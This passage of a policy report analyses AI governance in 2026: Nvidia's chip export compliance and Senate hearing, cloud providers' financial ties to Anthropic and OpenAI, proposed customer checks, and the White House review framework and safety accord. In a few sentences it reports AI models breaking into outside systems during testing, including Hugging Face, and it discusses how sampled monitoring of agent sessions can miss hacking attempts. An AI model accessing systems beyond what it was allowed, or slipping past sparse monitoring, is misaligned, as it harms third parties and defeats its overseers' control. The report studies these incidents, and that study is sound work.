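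Fleet Intelligence is consistent with the letter of Reber's statement because customers run the software themselves. But a smuggler would never volunteer to run it, and once Nvidia makes it a condition of sale, customers have about as much choice as they would under a legal mandate. The main differences are that Nvidia decides which customers must use the tool and can change that decision.

The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of what Nvidia sells. If the company earned $50,000 per chip, including networking equipment, its data-centre revenue for the October quarter would correspond to about 2.2 million chips, and the tool would cover less than 5% of that quarter's sales.

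### The rule of 19 November 2026

Location checks do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, and the export rules did little to restrict this until November 2026. The Commerce Department's new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an arms embargo. The test is where the ultimate parent company is based, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms.

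The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt from this requirement, though the exporter must report the sale. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The government has a security reason for the distinction, since it can inspect and punish American companies more easily. The exemption also gives American cloud providers an advantage over foreign rivals that they could hardly have gained by competing on price.

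The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency does not usually tell the public that others wrote its rule.

The rule threatens a fast-growing part of Nvidia's business. Quarterly revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises had almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion, and some of these customers are in the five countries. Yet Nvidia said on 30 November that it was applying the remote-access rules worldwide and would support a law giving them a firmer basis. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report describing the programme as a shift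 from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

In the same statement, Nvidia says it has always supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in America and allied countries. It had fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have made first access for Americans a legal duty. A company can sincerely follow a practice and still oppose a law that enforces it, but the law would have given American buyers who lost their place in the queue a protection that Nvidia's statement doesn't.

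### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia announced its new measures the day before Jensen Huang was due to face questions from Congress. He had resigned as chief executive in November and returned later that month with President Trump's support. For oversight, the main issue is his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that no sensitive information had changed hands and that the suspicion was mistaken, but conceded that he had not told the board or the government about the relationship, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

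At the same hearing Huang acknowledged for the first time that people had smuggled Nvidia's advanced chips into China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes his admission that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of diversion. In June 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

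Huang said Nvidia had complied with all US export controls and had never knowingly diverted its products. He said the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", and that the supply chain was too complicated to follow. Both statements can be true, because a lawful seller does not automatically break the law when a later owner smuggles the goods. But export law also treats a seller as knowing something if it was aware that it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. Whether Nvidia complied therefore depends on what its staff knew about particular customers, which a hearing can't settle.

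The Megaspeed case shows the limits of a seller's own checks. Nvidia inspected some of its shipments to Megaspeed, but the company then blocked some of the inspections. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put the company on a no-sale list. The inspections depended on the customer's consent, and pings would not have helped while the chips were in their boxes, where they often stayed for weeks or months before anyone installed them.

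To its credit, Nvidia used the sanction it had. It had also been deciding how closely to investigate a very profitable customer. Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating.

The Justice Department is also investigating. The Korea Times describes Teter's testimony to Congress the previous day as contradicting Huang's. Senators also asked about access to the president. Huang confirmed giving $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. The donation shows how close the company is to the government that licenses its exports, but it doesn't prove that the money bought a decision.

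Warren argued in her opening statement that the main issue was how Nvidia had profited at the expense of national security and why the government had let it, not Huang's private life (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

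### The defence bill of December 2026

Congress had been preparing new chip controls well before the hearing. In July, lawmakers moved three measures on exports to China into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The measures were the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, so it affects toolmakers more directly than Nvidia.

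The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia, AMD and other American chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the US government still allows into China case by case. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

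A ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because its forecast already excludes such sales to China. It would matter more if a president wanted to trade Blackwell chips for concessions from Beijing, because Congress would have removed the president's power to do so. Nvidia now says it trusts Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and how many. Nvidia thereby accepts a limit in principle but can still argue about where it should be set.

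As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that stay in it are very likely to become law. In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the bill, but the final version did not contain it.

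## Cloud providers as investors, suppliers and gatekeepers

Chipmakers have little control over chips they have shipped, while cloud providers keep the machines and measure how much each customer uses. Cloud providers could therefore help enforce safety rules and cut off customers that break them. But the largest providers also own stakes in the leading AI developers and count on them for years of future sales.

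### Who owns what, and who owes whom

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many of these ties public. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. At $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $221 billion and $206 billion. The article also reports that seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC took the remaining $6 billion.

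Anthropic, in turn, has promised the three big cloud providers minimum payments, which it owes even if it doesn't use the machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists these payments, using the company's amended prospectus.

| Cloud provider | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year | Share of Anthropic's computing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 14% |
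| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | 5% |
| **Total** | **$276.2 billion** | | **about $34 billion** | **31%** |

OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft held about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025, though later fundraising may have reduced that share. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia $30 billion. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue, according to Prior (2026). Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox.

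Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both of these competing developers. A rule that moved customers from one developer to the other would matter less to these investors than a rule that slowed both.

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic give them little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold shares without ordinary voting rights. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, so Amazon and Google cannot vote out directors who delay a model.

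Cloud providers have more influence as suppliers and distributors than as investors. Sales through their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A developer would find it hard to defy companies that run its models and bring in almost half its revenue.

### Amazon and Anthropic, worked through

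Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through loans that it could convert into shares. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought another $10 billion of non-voting stock, bringing its total investment to $18 billion. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If it spends that money evenly, at $11 billion a year, its payments will match Amazon's investment after about 20 months.

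Much of that money will come from sources other than Amazon. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold any shares to the public. Amazon also has to build the data centres and buy the chips and electricity, so Anthropic's payments are not pure profit. But the investment and the purchases do reinforce each other. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit line that lets it borrow more as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

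If Anthropic delayed a model, Amazon's loss would be roughly

L = s × ΔV + m × ΔR

Here, s is Amazon's share of Anthropic, ΔV is the fall in Anthropic's market value, ΔR is the cloud revenue Amazon loses, and m is its profit on each dollar of that revenue. Suppose the delay lowers Anthropic's value by 5%, or $75 billion, and Anthropic spends $1 billion less on Amazon's cloud, on which Amazon would have made a profit of 30 cents per dollar. Amazon would lose $11 billion on its shares (0.147 × $75 billion) and $0.3 billion on cloud services. Converting all the convertible notes it still holds would raise its stake to 23.8% and the loss on its shares to almost $18 billion.

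The minimum payments protect most of Amazon's cloud revenue from Anthropic, so a delay would hurt Amazon mainly by reducing the value of its stake. A 5% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon as much as losing a year of those payments.

That 5% is only an illustration, and a delay can also save an investor money. If releasing the model on time added ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that halved Anthropic's value, waiting would save 5% of that value on average, and Amazon would break even. An investor's caution can't replace a safety rule, because this calculation leaves out the harm to people who own no shares.

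The contracts also make it more expensive for Anthropic to stop work. It owes the three cloud providers about $4 billion for every six weeks, and on 30 November it announced a six-week delay to pretraining. That delay wasted little of the money because Anthropic could use the machines to serve customers or do other research. Halting all its work would cost far more.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. The company announced the pretraining delay 11 days after its shares began trading. This is evidence against the first conclusion, although six weeks is a small test.

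The Bank of England treated these arrangements as a danger to the financial system. In November 2026 its Financial Stability Report described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters, and warned that trouble in one place had become more likely to spread. Under the Amazon deal, for example, if Anthropic's sales collapsed, Amazon's shares in it would lose value just as Anthropic struggled to pay for its computing power. For now Anthropic can pay, since its cash, short-term investments and unused credit come to about twice the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027. But as investors and lenders depend more on a developer's growth, more people will object when a regulator wants the developer to stop.

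### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. According to public figures in the FTC staff's report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The published version blacks out many passages, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding concerns.

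The staff found that the investors received much more than shares. At least one cloud provider could see how many customers its partner had and how its revenue changed from week to week. Some providers had access to a developer's models, training methods and source code, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In at least one case the companies exchanged engineers, who might spend most of their time working with the other company.

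The agreements varied more in the rights they gave investors over developers' decisions. At least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the investor's executives consult with or advise the developer. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

The staff call the return flow of money "circular spending". Some of the companies presented their investments and the cloud contracts as separate matters, but internal documents suggested they were linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could rent them to others or use them itself if the partner ran out of money.

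The report warns that cloud providers might favour their partners over other developers when computing power is scarce, that developers might find it too costly to change providers, and that the providers might use confidential information to build competing products. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in an agency press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. But the partnerships also gave two young companies discounted access to machines they could not have afforded to build. Anthropic now offers Claude on all three of the largest clouds, though it is committed to minimum payments to them until at least 2033.

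The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (Ferguson, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). By August 2025, the law firm Troutman considered the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

The study was about competition, but one contract term it describes could affect safety. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A cautious developer might want to start with its own service, where it can watch for misuse most closely, and provide the model to other sellers a few weeks later.

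### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once tried to use their partnership for safety through a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful models. Microsoft (2023) said in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. The review, which included exploring what the model could do, had to come before the model's first release or its use in another product. The companies set up the process in 2021, two years before the White House pledges, and Microsoft named GPT-4 among the models that had gone through it.

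The idea was sound because Microsoft had its own safety staff, knew how customers would use the models, and had enough at stake to want to avoid a scandal. A second company also had to look at a model before public release, which few developers' frameworks require even now.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge. Microsoft reportedly went ahead against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance.

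If the report is accurate, Microsoft, the investor, evaded the check. Its statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could still be true, because the review could have taken place between the test and the worldwide release in March 2023. But the reported test shows why a private arrangement between two partners is weak. Microsoft had the model and the search engine, so it could start the test alone. OpenAI could have complained publicly or gone to court, but it would have been opposing the company that supplied its money and all its computing power.

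It is unclear whether the board still meets. OpenAI's current framework leaves release decisions to OpenAI alone.

### How a cloud provider could act as a checkpoint

A cloud provider could also check its customers on behalf of a government, as banks do for money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out this idea and describes four roles for providers: securing models against theft, keeping records of use, verifying who customers are and what they are doing, and enforcing rules by restricting access. Under the proposal, the checks would apply only to customers who use enough computing power for a frontier model, so almost all customers would be exempt.

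Once the provider knows which company is behind an account, it works out whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell from data they already collect for billing and maintenance, without reading the customer's files. Training typically keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while the load from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day.

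Next, the provider estimates the size of the run. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips of the H100 type for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. At 40% utilization, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the total is

50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

This is just above the 10^26 operations at which California's law applies. The provider knows the exact number of chips and hours, but may have to estimate the utilization. At 30% utilization, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, below the threshold. A customer could also divide the work between two providers, each of which would handle about 5 × 10^25 operations and have nothing to report.

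If the run is over the threshold, the provider keeps a record and, where the law requires it, tells the regulator. The regulator can compare this with the developer's own report and investigate any discrepancy. In serious cases, the provider cuts off the customer's access. Heim and colleagues regard this as more flexible than an export control, which has to work before a chip leaves the country. A government that discovers a dangerous project later can still stop the rental.

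The main limit is that a cloud provider can see that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot check what the model is learning from or whether anyone has run a safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses protected hardware, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their secrets, but that would need more research. They also warn that strict checks in one country could send developers to another, and that American providers might lose foreign customers who don't want a US company reporting on them.

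### The Commerce Department's customer rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have made some of this compulsory. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. It would not have covered American customers, who included most of the leading developers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers above a high threshold, so that the government could also find risks at home. California's SB 1047 would have required checks on any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

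Microsoft publicly called for know-your-customer checks on powerful AI in 2023, before the department made its proposal. Supporting the checks fits its interests, since a company of its size already checks its business customers, but Microsoft would also have accepted a duty to report on some of them.

The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation did not remove the proposal's whole legal basis, because the proposal also relied on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. It is unclear whether the department still plans to finish the rule. The chip rule of November 2026 uses chip licences to limit what Chinese-owned companies can rent, but it does not create a general record of who trains large models.

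Cloud providers have not filled the gap on their own. The 2023 White House commitments did not include customer checks, and Amazon and Microsoft are not part of the 2026 White House accord.

### Can a company police its own investment?

The case for giving cloud providers this job is that nobody else outside the developer can watch a training run as it happens. Nvidia knows who bought a chip but usually not how it is being used, evaluators test existing models, and regulators have to rely on developers' reports. Heim and colleagues note that those reports may become less reliable as developers gain more reason to hide their results.

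This argument has weakened for the biggest developers since 2024 because they now spread their work over many suppliers. Amazon accounts for only 12% of the value of Anthropic's computing commitments and Google for 14%. Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX, according to an announcement by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. No single provider sees all of a developer's work, so a government would have to collect and combine the providers' records.

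Amazon's conflict of interest has meanwhile grown. Cutting off Anthropic would mean acting against a customer that owes it at least $110 billion and in which it holds a stake worth twice that. Anthropic can cancel the contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Cutting off service without a legal order might be such a breach, so Amazon could lose the whole contract if it did so as a precaution.

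A provider might also be too strict. Anthropic's prospectus lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors as well as suppliers. If Google could block Anthropic's next model as too risky to run, it could delay a rival to its own Gemini models. Google also trains Gemini on its own machines, so it would be keeping records on itself. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a provider's internal use, because otherwise a company could escape them by not calling itself a customer.

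These problems affect some of the four roles much more than others. A record of computing use is hard to falsify on a large scale. The 60-day run described above would produce a bill of about $144 million at $2 per chip-hour, and an inspector could compare the record with that bill and with the data centre's electricity use. Deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to shut down requires judgement, which a company's interests can affect without leaving a trace. Cloud providers are therefore much better suited to keeping the records, under threat of a fine for false ones, than to deciding whom to cut off. A government order to cut off a customer would also protect the provider from the customer's claim that it had broken the contract.

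## The White House agreements of 2026

The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's order on AI and opposed state laws, but in 2026 it began making its own arrangements with developers of frontier models. Over the summer, officials and companies worked out a confidential process for reviewing models before release. In September, six companies signed a public agreement on how they would supervise themselves. Both arrangements are formally voluntary, and companies helped shape them.

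### The order Trump rejected and the one he signed

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the Washington lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as not wanting to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

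Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former Trump AI adviser David Sacks reportedly persuaded the White House to drop the order. Semafor attributes their success to allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who want AI to develop as fast as possible. People with this view argue that regulation could make the United States lose its narrow lead over China.

OpenAI supported the order, according to one person familiar with the matter. It had already given a federal testing body access to its models, so a government review would have changed less for OpenAI than for a competitor without such an agreement. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta compete with OpenAI, so both men had a commercial reason to resist a rule that suited OpenAI. They may also have shared the worry about China.

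The shelved draft would have created some oversight of powerful new models but no official licensing regime. The main known difference between it and the signed order is the time allowed for review. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had a much longer review window. The order that Trump signed privately on 2 June allows the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

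The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the process, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They had to develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities, set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers to provide early access to those models. The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that level.

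Early access lets "trusted partners" strengthen their cybersecurity, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). For example, if a new model can find unknown flaws in banking software, a bank could use it to find and repair them before attackers get the model. This is a sensible use of a delay, but not a full safety review. The June benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not have counted as a covered model.

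The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to the "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary form, and Skadden thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

If a leading developer's closest competitor is three months behind, a full month-long review uses up a third of its lead. When every leading developer goes through the same review, their order of release hardly changes. A company loses the most when it has to wait and its competitor doesn't, so it matters a great deal which models the framework covers.

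### A rulebook the public can't read

On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. The administration did not plan to publish it. Much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources and press reports, which Nolan (2026) compiles in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

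The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, a wider scope than the June order's focus on hacking. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Developers can hand over a covered model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the administration review it.

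Officials reportedly want models for review that are as close to launch-ready as possible. This addresses one criticism of the 2023 White House pledge, that experts might test a version that later training would change. But a company with a finished model and a launch date will be more reluctant to fix whatever the reviewers find.

According to an Axios report that Nolan quotes, submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use the model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would address a danger that rules on public release do not cover, because developers use unreleased models internally, including for research on later ones. A full review would then interrupt that work for up to 30 days, about twice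 the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced as an experiment in November. It is unclear how strict the limit is.

There is a good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But this doesn't justify withholding the definition of a covered model or the steps of the review.

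On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some portions may have to stay confidential but asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It adds that Congress needs the text to write a law. The signatories include the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. These groups are unlikely to agree on how strict AI rules should be, which makes their agreement on publication more persuasive.

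The letter also warns that the process gives the government power to deny or restrict the public's access to a model. It gives no such power formally, because a developer may legally refuse to take part, but refusing could hurt companies that depend on the government for other things, as Nvidia does for export licences. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had warned in August of a "de facto licensing regime". By December the administration was in practice requiring approval before the release of advanced models, which matched Thierer's description better than the order's own assurance.

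Representative Lori Trahan, who wants stronger federal rules, also objected to the secrecy. She argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Open-weight models and smaller developers

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the August framework. This is a strange gap for a review before release, since developers cannot take back weights once they have published them. The framework also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though Chinese developers would probably not have volunteered them for review.

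The exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face less delay. Nvidia, which attended the August meeting, publishes open-weight models and can release them without waiting. It also sells chips to others who train or run such models. But some smaller open-weight developers fear that the exclusion will hurt them, because customers may prefer "government-approved" closed models. A hospital choosing between two models might take a federal review as a sign of quality, even if the reviewers looked only for national security threats and never checked the model's medical advice.

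For a small developer of closed models, uncertainty is a bigger problem. Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan's source. A start-up that wants to launch its first commercial model in October might not know whether officials would consider the model state-of-the-art. If it submits the model and waits 30 days, it loses a month of sales, with no other product to sell. If it goes ahead and officials object, it may lose government customers. OpenAI can ask the officials it has been negotiating with, and it keeps earning money from its existing models during a review.

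ARI and its co-signatories warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture". The industry's influence is clear, since the June order told agencies to work with developers on the framework. But Wei and colleagues don't count influence as capture unless the result harms the public, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the text.

### The four layers of the September accord

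The September accord, by contrast, is public. It was signed five weeks before the midterm elections. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems during testing, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

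On 29 September, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House. He and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, so the accord is about existing models as well as future ones. It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the controls and audits that each company promises:

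1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. **Internal monitoring.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
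3. **Outside assessment.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board oversees this work. The people who run the controls report to it, as do both sets of auditors, and it must see that the company fixes what they find.

American public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. The model is reasonable because people with different bosses look at the same work. But for public companies, the law requires the outside audit, accounting standards come from outside the company, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish false figures. The accord has no equivalent of these, and it doesn't settle who qualifies as an independent auditor.

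The weakest words in the accord are "as intended", because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer reviews a random 1% of its AI agents' sessions for signs of hacking. In one month, agents try to break into outside systems in 50 separate sessions. The chance that the review misses all 50 is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. An auditor who only checked whether the developer reviewed 1% of sessions could still give it a clean report. A better audit would ask whether 1% is enough, and the accord's wording doesn't require that question. The outside review of procedures in Anthropic's own policy has a similar limit.

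The accord also doesn't define "frontier model" or set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Companies must resolve problems promptly, but if they can't, the accord doesn't require them to stop training or selling the model. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stronger on this point because companies promised to hold such models back.

An internal team can find a danger and still have no effect. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Company emails reportedly show executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Reporting to a board committee could help in such a case by letting the team bypass the executives who wanted to hurry.

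A board committee's power depends on who chooses the directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him. Both companies could meet the accord's requirement for an independent committee, but Anthropic's committee would find it easier to resist its chief executive.

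Some of the promises are easier to verify than those of 2023. A company either has an independent board committee for AI safety or it doesn't. If it falsely told customers that it had one, the Federal Trade Commission would have a fairly clear case of deception. Companies could also copy the four layers into the safety frameworks that California's law requires them to follow, though the accord doesn't require this. The state could then fine a company that skipped its outside assessment, at least until the company changed its framework.

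### Zuckerberg's draft and two missing signatures

Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation the week before the signing, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support among the lunch guests.

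Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to both outlets, but nobody in these reports disputes the account.

Zuckerberg had helped stop a federal order on oversight in May, and in September he wrote a voluntary alternative to regulation, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory of pledges would predict. If the accord cost Meta an extra $20 million and a compulsory law would cost it $1 billion, the accord would be worth signing if it lowered the chance of such a law by at least two percentage points. The Speaker also has more say than almost anyone over which bills reach a vote in the House. Zuckerberg may also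 have had other reasons. That summer, one of Meta's models had broken into another company's systems after an outside testing firm misconfigured an evaluation.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, for reasons that are unclear. Bezos stepped down as chief executive in 2021, so he may not have represented Amazon there.

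The table shows which of the eight companies signed the two earlier texts.

| Company | White House pledge (2023) | EU code of practice (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |

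Meta and Nvidia, which reportedly did the most to bring about the accord, are also the two companies that stayed out of the regulator-backed EU code. Amazon and Microsoft joined the EU code but not the accord. Because both still have their own safety frameworks as well, their absence from the accord is poor evidence that they object to safety commitments in general.

The accord applies to signatories only as model developers. Huang's signature commits Nvidia to controls on its models but doesn't affect whom it sells chips to, and Pichai's doesn't require Google to check who rents its computing power. Even if Amazon and Microsoft had signed, the accord would not have covered chip sales or computing rentals.

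The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The Frontier Model Forum already had a similar purpose. The new group lacks the two largest cloud providers but includes xAI and Nvidia, which were not members of the Forum in mid-2025. It could do some good if it brings xAI closer to the other companies' standards. But it also gives the companies another place to write standards without a public body or independent researchers taking part.

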